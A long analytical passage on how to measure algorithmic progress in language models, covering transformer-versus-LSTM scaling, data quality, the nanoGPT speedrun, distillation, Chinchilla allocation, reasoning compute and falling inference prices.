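The size of the gain to be explained is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the regression study extrapolated that figure for 2014 to 2023. Halving the compute required every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. The reconstructed 6,930-fold gain would be 7% of that total and 77% of its doublings. Gundlach and colleagues repeat the 6,930-fold figure in their 2026 ICML abstract. In the abstract of their November 2026 revision, they give no total and say only that they can account for most of the gain.

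### Whose gain it is

The worked example raises compute from 10^19 to 10^23 operations, which would take about six and a half years at the 4.2-fold yearly growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for the largest models. The next table gives the compute an LSTM would need to match each result, as a multiple of 10^19 operations.

| | 10^19 operations | 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 10,000 |
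| Transformer | 240 | 95 million |

If we switch to the transformer first, it accounts for a factor of 240 and the extra compute for a factor of 400,000. If we add the compute first, the compute accounts for a factor of 10,000 and the transformer for 9,500. The transformer's share of the doublings is 30% in the first case and 50% in the second. As with new seed and fertilizer, part of the gain, here a factor of 40, appears only when both are present.

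A regression on dates attributes the whole factor of 40 to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that have the same design but use increasing amounts of compute. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer. Dividing the 63% by the number of researchers would make the researchers look productive even if they had done no work since adopting the design.

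Holding compute fixed removes the part of the gain that depends on scale. According to Forethought's account of the results, the estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did and 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 operations. With compute fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Using the slower rate would roughly halve an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, and nearly all of what remains would still come from the single switch to transformers.

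Gundlach and colleagues state in one passage that the gain at 10^18 operations is only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in ten years. That conflicts with their measurements, which already show a 26-fold gain at about a thirtieth of that compute. The 155-fold figure fits the rest of their results better.

Even the fixed-compute figure may not show what researchers would have achieved if compute had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. Similarly, plant breeders who expect farmers to use plenty of fertilizer develop crops that grow well with it. If computers had stopped improving in 2017, AI researchers might have looked for better small models and found them.

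Forethought adds that growing compute makes such ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it. On that view, the people who found it in 2017 brought forward a discovery that growing compute made likely sooner or later. This limits the credit due to a particular group of researchers more than the credit due to research as a whole.

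### Transformers and parallel chips

Transformers have another advantage over LSTMs that doesn't show up in a count of arithmetic operations. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. The chip can still work on many texts at once, but not on all the tokens within a text.

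At each position, a transformer looks back directly at the earlier tokens instead of keeping a running summary of them. The whole text is available during training, so the chip can work on every position at once. Two models that need the same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of time to train. Gundlach and colleagues count operations, so they probably understate the practical gain from switching to transformers.

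This also makes the top-right entry in the table, an LSTM trained with 10^23 operations, more doubtful. Computing power has grown largely by adding chips and by having each chip do more at once. Much of that growth would have been hard for an LSTM to use, so compute without the transformer might have been worth much less than 10,000.

*Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (Martin and Cundy, 2017) showed a way around this obstacle for recurrent networks whose steps are linear, meaning that each new summary is a scaled version of the old one plus something new. A chip can combine such steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, just as a large enough group of people could add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds. The method sped up several existing designs by up to nine times. *ParaRNN* (2025) extends parallel training to recurrent networks with non-linear steps,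 like those of an LSTM, and reports training times comparable to a transformer's.

So recurrent networks were slow on parallel chips because of the methods available in 2017, not because of an inherent limit, and the transformer offered an easy way to avoid the problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that hardware changes since 2019 have presumably also made graphics chips better suited to transformers, in ways that their advertised speed may not show. Some of the progress that studies credit to hardware may therefore depend on the use of transformers.

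### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM run used less than 10^17 operations, but the conclusion is about runs of 10^22 or more. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and reports, based on a conversation with Gundlach, that a shortage of compute kept the experiments small.

Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated advantage between 3 × 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 operations. An advantage that grows as C^0.4 rises 180-fold over that range, while one that grows as C^0.3 rises 49-fold. With the transformer's α at 0.094, these exponents correspond to LSTM α values of 0.067 and 0.072. Using 0.072 would cut the reconstructed total from 6,930 to about 1,900. The transformer's α agrees with another study that used the same tokenizer and got 0.092 to 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale,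 so the LSTM's α has no such check.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate, but they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study and gave it a single layer at every size. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By a rough conversion with the fitted curve, that is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, more than the transformer's measured advantage at the smallest scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size could shrink the gap or change its slope, and that finding good ones for transformers took the field years.

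In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM called xLSTM reached a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison is still the right one for history, because developers in 2017 had to choose between the transformer and the LSTMs of the time. But it doesn't show that recurrent networks inherently scale badly. Part of the 725-fold gain comes from thousands of researchers continuing to improve the transformer while most of them dropped the LSTM.

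The result is also sensitive to what the reconstruction leaves out:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** Forethought cites studies that put their gain at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. Commenters on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, derive factors of 3 to 6. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total to about 24,000, above the target.
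- **Data and tokenizers.** The 6,930 does not include the factors of 3 and 1.6 that appear in the small-scale total. Multiplying them in gives about 33,000.
- **Longer context.** *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that methods for handling longer texts must explain some of the measured gain. If the reconstruction accounts for nearly everything without them, it probably has errors elsewhere.

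The close match with the regression is weak evidence that either number is right, because the regression's interval is so wide that very different reconstructions would also have fallen inside it.

The claim that the gain from switching to transformers grows with compute is better supported, since the advantage rose from 6-fold to 26-fold within the range of the experiments. Observational studies can hardly test this claim. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 work on benchmarks, assume that a year of progress brings the same improvement at every compute budget. They acknowledge that the improvement may be greater at larger budgets, but leave the question open because they lack direct evidence at very different scales.

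### Newer experiments

In September 2026, Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* described a larger set of ablations, with up to 10^19 operations per run. The ablations cover seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, an open model. Every recipe is a transformer, so the results don't include any gains from the switch from LSTMs.

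At 10^19 operations, six years of changes to the models reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. Better training data reduced it much more. Performance here means the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, which is noisier than loss but closer to what users want.

The figure of 3.7 supports Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements to the transformer have brought little gain at a fixed, modest scale. But the Dwarkesh article warns against concluding that the work was unimportant. Larger models fail in new ways. The signals that guide learning can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. Much model research has gone into preventing such failures, and its benefit does not show up in small runs that would not have failed anyway. Gundlach and colleagues also found that several refinements made training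 more stable even though they saved few operations.

Cunningham and colleagues report a much faster rate. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, in a comparison that did not include an LSTM. This does not contradict the ablations, because training time also falls when software makes fuller use of the same chip, which a count of operations leaves out. It shows that research at a fixed level of performance can bring large practical reductions in training time that neither the ablations nor the scaling experiments measure.

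Developers now routinely test for scale dependence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team tried every change to its training recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and kept those that reliably saved compute across model sizes. Such records would settle much of the dispute over slopes, because they compare old and new methods at several sizes with everything else held constant. Gundlach and colleagues ran such comparisons for the LSTM, Adam, and the four refinements as a group, but not for each refinement separately.

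Scale dependence cannot fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.

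## Language models: data quality and the allocation of compute

Better training data can be mistaken for a better algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It then writes a filter that removes spam and badly written pages, trains an identical model on 20 billion tokens of the remaining text, and gets the same test score. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so it falls from 6 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A study that records only tokens and compute will report a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the laboratory changed only the training data.

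Epoch AI includes data in its definition of software progress and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Though the name makes little difference to predictions of how much compute the next model will need, it matters for estimates of research productivity, because much of the better data comes from people and computers that a count of AI researchers leaves out.

### Changing the data with a fixed recipe

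The cleanest way to measure the effect of data is to train the same model on different text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made this a contest in *DataComp-LM*, using 240 trillion tokens they collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose which text to keep, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and test it on 53 tasks.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. Their best data came from a simple classifier that learned to tell examples of good text from random web pages and kept the top 10% of pages. When the examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 35.7 on a group of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model of the same size, trained with the same compute, scored 41.0 when the examples were a mixture of written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for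 simple explanations.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used an existing language model to choose training text. Meta's Llama-3-70B graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and kept the pages it graded 3 or higher, which produced FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for the same model trained on the wider FineWeb collection.

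The table gives the savings in compute from these experiments and from the Dwarkesh ablations.

| Better data | Compared with | Same recipe? | Test result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix, another public dataset | yes | same MMLU score | 8-fold |
| Li and colleagues' data | FineWeb-Edu | yes | 1 point higher on MMLU | 2-fold |
| Li and colleagues' data | Meta's data for Llama 2 | no | 5 points higher on MMLU | 7-fold |
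| Li and colleagues' data | Meta's data for Llama 3 | no | 2.5 points lower on MMLU | 6.6-fold |
| Public data from 2025 | Public data from 2019 | yes | same average on ten easy tests | 12-fold |

The comparisons with Meta's models are the weakest, because both the training recipes and the data differed. The 12-fold saving comes from replacing the 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, with UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset whose filter learned to predict which text would improve a model's performance. That is more than three times the 3.7-fold saving from six years of changes to the models.

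Multiplying the separate savings from models and data gives 12 × 3.7 = 44, but moving from the 2019 model and data to the 2025 versions of both raised efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Either much of the gain from data overlaps with the gain from models, or at least one of the separate figures is too high. Dwarkesh reports little interaction between the two, since adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But raising a score by one point may take much more compute at some score levels than at others, so effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute.

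The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting broad web text, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and computer code. Text prediction therefore can't show which dataset is better, and researchers use tests of knowledge and reasoning instead. A model trained on data selected to resemble those tests will do well on them. Li and colleagues ruled out the possibility that test questions in the training text had inflated their model's MMLU score. After they deleted the questions they could find, the model scored 52.7% instead of 51.8%. A filter can still favour text that resembles a test without containing any of its questions.

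Most of these experiments used small models. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked almost the same at 3 billion parameters as at 7 billion. The ranking may carry over to larger models even if the size of the saving does not. Dwarkesh suggests that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too, so data selection may help them less. Strict filters also leave too little text for large training runs. Training on 15 trillion tokens would mean going through FineWeb-Edu more than eleven times, and repeating a small, clean dataset that many times usually works worse than using a larger, messier one once.

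### Changing the algorithm with fixed data

The nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, is a public contest to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 in the least time. Participants all use the same FineWeb text and eight Nvidia H100 chips, so any time they save comes from better methods. The table shows the record at several dates.

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
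|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| October 2026, before the latest record | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | about 400 |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 3.0 times for ideas they adapted and 1.6 times for ideas they invented. Most of the speed-up therefore came from research done elsewhere. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the calculation that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens. Dividing the 31-fold gain by the contest's 36 contributors would credit them with that library and much other outside work.

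The contest's pace also looks so fast because the starting program was well behind the research of 2024, and the first 20 records mostly caught up. Hans Gundlach, who led the reconstruction of old language models, measures the gain over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he estimates that efficiency at fixed data and model size rose about 1.6-fold a year.

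Gundlach finds that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that faster code contributed a factor of only about 1.1. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes roughly 19 seconds of savings during a stretch of 2025 to changes in the model and training method, and 9 to engineering. Those 9 seconds were only about 5% of the record at the time, so the two accounts are compatible.

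*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) set the latest record, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This change sped up training by more than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. If it counts in full, the average gain since 2019 rises from 1.6-fold to about 2.4-fold a year. But the hints probably help most when a tiny model has only seconds to learn common phrases. A large model learns such phrases early in a long training run, so the method may speed up its training much less.

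Other tricks from the speedrun have the same weakness. In Dwarkesh's ablations, the 3.7-fold gain from models took six years, while the speedrun gained about 30-fold between its start and early 2026. The ablations used published recipes designed to work at many sizes, whereas speedrun contestants can tune every setting for one small model and one target loss. Some of their ideas do carry over to large models. The Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that a contestant invented for the speedrun, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

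The record time excludes the computing used to test failed ideas. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students worked through a couple of dozen ideas to save 0.6 seconds. Because results vary by chance from run to run, they trained each promising version eight or ten times to check whether a difference was real. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a related contest in which participants may change little except the optimizer. AI agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time, and cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

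### Whether most algorithmic progress is data progress

Before most of these results appeared, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023 although its design and training method are almost the same. Millidge credits the data, because Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Nobody measures recall of obscure forum posts from 2008, at which Llama 2 would probably still do better.

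Millidge based this judgment on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. The Dwarkesh ablations are close to that experiment, and their result supports his judgment for small models and easy tests.

Gundlach draws a different conclusion from attempts to reproduce GPT-2. He says OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens by repeating a much smaller collection of text roughly ten times. Andrej Karpathy later matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Reproducing the smallest GPT-2 took only a tenth as many tokens as the original. But Karpathy also went through the text only once and matched the amount of text to the size of the model. Gundlach suspects that better text alone saved a factor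 of 2 to 4, and concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it".

Some of this dispute is about which measure to use. A study of how well models predict Wikipedia text can miss most of the benefit of data designed to teach mathematics. The 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' regression comes from studies of that kind. Gundlach and colleagues can therefore account for most of its doublings without data, while data could still explain most of the improvement on other tests. Gundlach finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

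Another objection is that better synthetic data is a result of better algorithms, since someone had to find out how to generate it. This is reasonable if "algorithm" means any new knowledge about how to train a model, but we would still need to count the people and computers that produced the data.

### Who earns the credit for better data

Researchers designed the filter for FineWeb-Edu and used Llama-3-70B to grade the pages. The people who wrote those pages and ran the web archive also contributed, but received nothing for it. Reddit users did some of the selection for other datasets by voting on links and explanations.

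The researchers contributed largely by trying things out. Penedo and colleagues expected deleting duplicate pages across the whole archive to help, but it hardly did. The pages that survived from the older parts of the archive were worse than those deleted. Penedo and colleagues also devised 16 filters by comparing good text with bad, tested them all by training models, and kept three. Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality did little to identify good training text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dwarkesh cites, notes that automated researchers could do much of this kind of work simply by running experiments.

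For such experiments, Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 hours of H100 time on more than 70 test models, and another 6,000 hours applying their classifier to the archive. At the speed of Li and colleagues' training runs, about 1.5 × 10^18 operations an hour, the total comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than Li and colleagues used to train their final model. The experiments are worth the compute if many developers use the data, as they have, but a measure that counts only each developer's own training run leaves that compute out.

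Companies also pay people to write data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply it, at about $1 billion each, most of it from the large AI laboratories. Doctors and scientists write questions, with answers and reasoning, for models to learn from. Dividing $2 billion by a wage of $100,000, as Bloom and colleagues do for research spending, gives the equivalent of 20,000 full-time researchers, who are left out of a count of the laboratories' own staff.

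This omission affects the measured growth of research effort as well as its level. Millidge has no firm data, but thinks it plausible that spending on data has been growing three- or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If so, research effort has grown faster than the number of AI researchers, and estimates of r based on that number are too high.

### Synthetic data and distillation

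Developers can also use a strong model to write training text, called synthetic data, for a weaker one. Training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher) is called distillation.

Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text to reach a certain score, but only 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model. The student's training compute falls from 3 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^22 operations, which looks like a fivefold algorithmic gain. But generating the teacher's text also takes compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a teacher with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^24 operations to generate a trillion tokens.

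| | Ordinary text | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^23 |
| Writing the text | none | 10 × 10^23 |
| Total | 3 × 10^23 | 10.6 × 10^23 |

The method that looks five times as efficient uses three and a half times as much compute, even before counting the compute used to train the teacher model. It still makes sense if a developer wants a small model that takes little compute to run, or uses the same text to train twenty student models.

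Grading text takes much less compute than writing it. Llama-3-70B graded 460,000 pages. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, reading them took about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than 2% of the compute in one of Penedo and colleagues' longer training runs. The hidden compute therefore matters much more for synthetic data than for filtered web text.

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the question. Someone asking how much compute it takes to train the next student to a given score can leave it out, because the teacher already exists. An estimate of how far AI would have progressed with less compute should include it, because the student's training text would not exist without the teacher. A forecast that holds compute fixed and assumes that small models will keep improving at their past pace wrongly leaves it out, since each generation of students has learned from a teacher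 trained with more compute than the previous one.

### The Chinchilla correction

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The finding is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

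With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A budget of 4.8 × 10^22 operations is then enough for 20 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. A developer who preferred a model four times as large could afford only a quarter of the text:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large for its text | 80 billion | 100 billion | 1.25 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
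| Chinchilla's division | 20 billion | 400 billion | 20 | 4.8 × 10^22 |

A simplified scaling law shows what the mistake costs. Suppose that at the best division half of the reducible error comes from having too few parameters and half from having too little text, and that each half shrinks with the cube root of its cause. Set the total at the best division to 1. With four times the parameters and a quarter of the text it becomes

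0.5 ÷ 4^(1/3) + 0.5 × 4^(1/3) = 1.11

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so when both grow together the error shrinks with the sixth root of compute. Removing the extra 11% by adding compute would take about 1.9 times as much (1.11^6), while the better division removes it without extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold saving for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023.

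Large language models before Chinchilla had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token of text per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with roughly the same compute, and it outperformed Gopher.

The correction is a clear example of progress from an idea. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of later work, developers had the wrong rule because the 2020 study used small models, left some of their parameters out of the count, and gave every run the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate gradually rises. The right rule let developers train a better model on the same budget, and that model was also smaller and so cheaper to run.

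### Training past the best division

Many developers now depart from Chinchilla's division on purpose. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. This is almost 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, about the limit Dwarkesh gives for current frontier models. Under the simplified law, Llama 3 used about five times as much training compute as the model that would reach the same loss with the least compute. But that model would have had about 35 billion parameters and needed more than four times as much compute per token to run.

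A study that counts only training compute would therefore record a fivefold loss of efficiency, even though the developer had deliberately and sensibly departed from the Chinchilla rule, using more compute in training to reduce the cost of running the model. Lower running costs had become more valuable because more people were using language models.

This also affects the comparison between Llama 3 and Li and colleagues' model, which has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3's extra text had limited value for a model of its size. Under the simplified law, increasing an 8-billion-parameter model's training text from 2.6 to 15 trillion tokens cuts the reducible error by about 13%, half of what the same increase in compute would achieve if the model grew too. Some of the 6.6-fold saving therefore comes from stopping training earlier, not from better text.

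### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which the model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Dwarkesh attributes much of the progress of the last two years to it.

This compute is easy to miss because it involves very little text from outside the model. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters pre-trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. It then makes 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, or another 10 trillion tokens. Writing these tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from them takes about six, so this stage uses 8 × 10^24 operations. A study that counted only pre-training would miss more than half of the training compute and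 overstate the methods' efficiency by a factor of 2.3.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which shifts compute from training to running the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

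If that estimate is right, the two models in the table perform equally well. One is the 100-billion-parameter model, which reasons for 10,000 tokens per answer. The other is a conventional model that answers in 1,000 tokens but is trained with ten times the compute, using about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. For simplicity, the example leaves out reinforcement learning.

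| | Training | Each answer | Total for 10 billion answers | Total for 100 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, short answers | 6 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 12 × 10^25 |
| Smaller model, long reasoning | 0.6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 21 × 10^25 |

At 10 billion answers, the reasoning model needs only 40% as much total compute, but at 100 billion it needs 1.7 times as much. The totals are equal at about 40 billion answers. Counting only training compute gives a tenfold gain in all three cases.

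A better division of compute is an idea if someone has learned how to get more from the same total, counting every stage that contributes to the result. Chinchilla meets this standard on training compute alone. Reasoning meets it for hard problems that few people ask, but not for easy questions that billions of people ask, unless the model also learns when a short answer is enough. Reinforcement learning contributed an idea even where total compute rose, because earlier models could not have used 10,000 extra tokens as well, however much the developer was willing to spend.

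The best division of compute also changes when chips get cheaper or users ask more questions, even if nobody has learned anything new. A developer will then choose a different model size, amount of text and length of reasoning. A regression of test scores on pre-training compute alone will overestimate algorithmic progress when spending moves to a later stage, and underestimate it when spending moves into pre-training.

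## The falling price of AI performance: algorithms, hardware and competition

Researchers can measure progress in running language models, as opposed to training them, by tracking the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The best-known recent estimate is that this price falls 13-fold a year. But companies set these prices, so a fall can come from cheaper chips or lower profit margins as well as from better methods.

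### The 13-fold estimate

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI that uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The researchers calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years. They counted the cost of a whole answer, so a model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens is no cheaper.

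One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

| Performance measured | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 13-fold |
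| Games | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has only just reached | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 4.7-fold |

Earlier studies tracked the price per token. In 2024 the investment firm a16z estimated that it fell tenfold each year. Epoch AI later found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Prices per token became a poor guide once models began to reason at length.

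### The factors in a price

The price of an answer depends on five things:

price = (operations per token × tokens per answer × markup) ÷ (operations a dollar buys × share of capacity in use)

- Operations per token depend mainly on the model's size. A conventional model uses about two for each parameter.
- Tokens per answer include any reasoning that the user doesn't see.
- The markup is the price divided by the company's cost. At 1, the company makes no profit.
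- Operations a dollar buys is the number a chip could do for each dollar of its cost if it always ran at full speed.
- The share of capacity in use is lower than 100% because chips wait for data from memory and stand idle when there are few customers.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a similar breakdown and calls it an open question how much algorithmic progress there has been in running models.

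Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per answer, a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 operations, the chips run at 25% of capacity and the company charges 2.5 times its costs. The company then charges $1 for a thousand answers. The table shows two ways for that price to fall to 10 cents.

| | At first | Mostly hardware and margin | Mostly algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a dollar buys | 2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
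| Operations per token | 2 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 0.5 × 10^11 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of capacity in use | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Markup | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Price of 1,000 answers | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

Customers see the price fall tenfold in both cases. In the first, a smaller model cuts the price by a factor of 1.25, and cheaper chips, fuller use of them and lower profits together cut it by a factor of 8. In the second, a smaller model and shorter answers together cut the price by a factor of 8, and cheaper chips cut it by the remaining factor of 1.25.

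The share of capacity in use is hard to classify. It rises when engineers write better software for serving many users at once, but also when more customers arrive. If better software explained the whole rise from 25% to 40%, methods would account for a twofold saving in the first case rather than a 1.25-fold one.

### Removing competition and hardware

Hans Gundlach has also tried to isolate the algorithmic part of the price fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 out of archived web pages, taking the cheapest seller of each model. They multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. They then estimated how fast the cost fell at a fixed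 score:

log(cost of the benchmark) = constant + b × score + c × time

Here the score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and c is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost.

Gundlach and colleagues' main sample contains only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the estimate with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models compete to run the same product, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. The researchers then divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs. The table gives the yearly fall at each step, with 90% intervals in brackets.

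| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Good-value models | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Good-value open models | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Good-value open models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open models, without hardware gains | 0.85-fold (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9-fold (1.0 to 3.6) |

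Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the third row that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given score to about a third each year. They have too little data on SWE-bench Verified to make a similar estimate.

The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chip costs fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the Epoch AI analysis they cite found that performance per dollar rose 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold, which is a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

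A bigger problem is that, among all open models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score did not fall once the hardware gains were removed (last row of the table). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers aim for other qualities, such as speed. The rule for choosing good-value models also tends to make the fall in cost look steeper. The earliest models have few rivals, so expensive ones stay in the sample, while an equally expensive model released a year later drops out. The threefold figure therefore describes progress in the best-value models, not in the average model.

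Even that figure reflects more than better methods. Open-weight prices still depend on how fully sellers use their chips and on any change in their margins. Distillation and longer training also make models cheaper to run, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold in these ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the threefold gain therefore probably comes from extra training compute, which the price per answer hardly reflects.

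If these results apply to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, algorithms (3.2-fold) and hardware (1.43-fold) together account for a factor of roughly 4.6, which leaves a factor of 2.8 unexplained. Falling margins may be part of it, but so may differences between the benchmarks and dates that the two studies used.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference in price declines between closed and open models as the effect of competition. On GPQA, the price decline for all good-value models is 1.2 times the decline for open ones, while on AIME it is 2.5 times. The effect of competition should not depend much on the subject of the test, so closed developers may instead have made faster technical progress in mathematics. If so, using only open models removes some real algorithmic progress along with profit margins.

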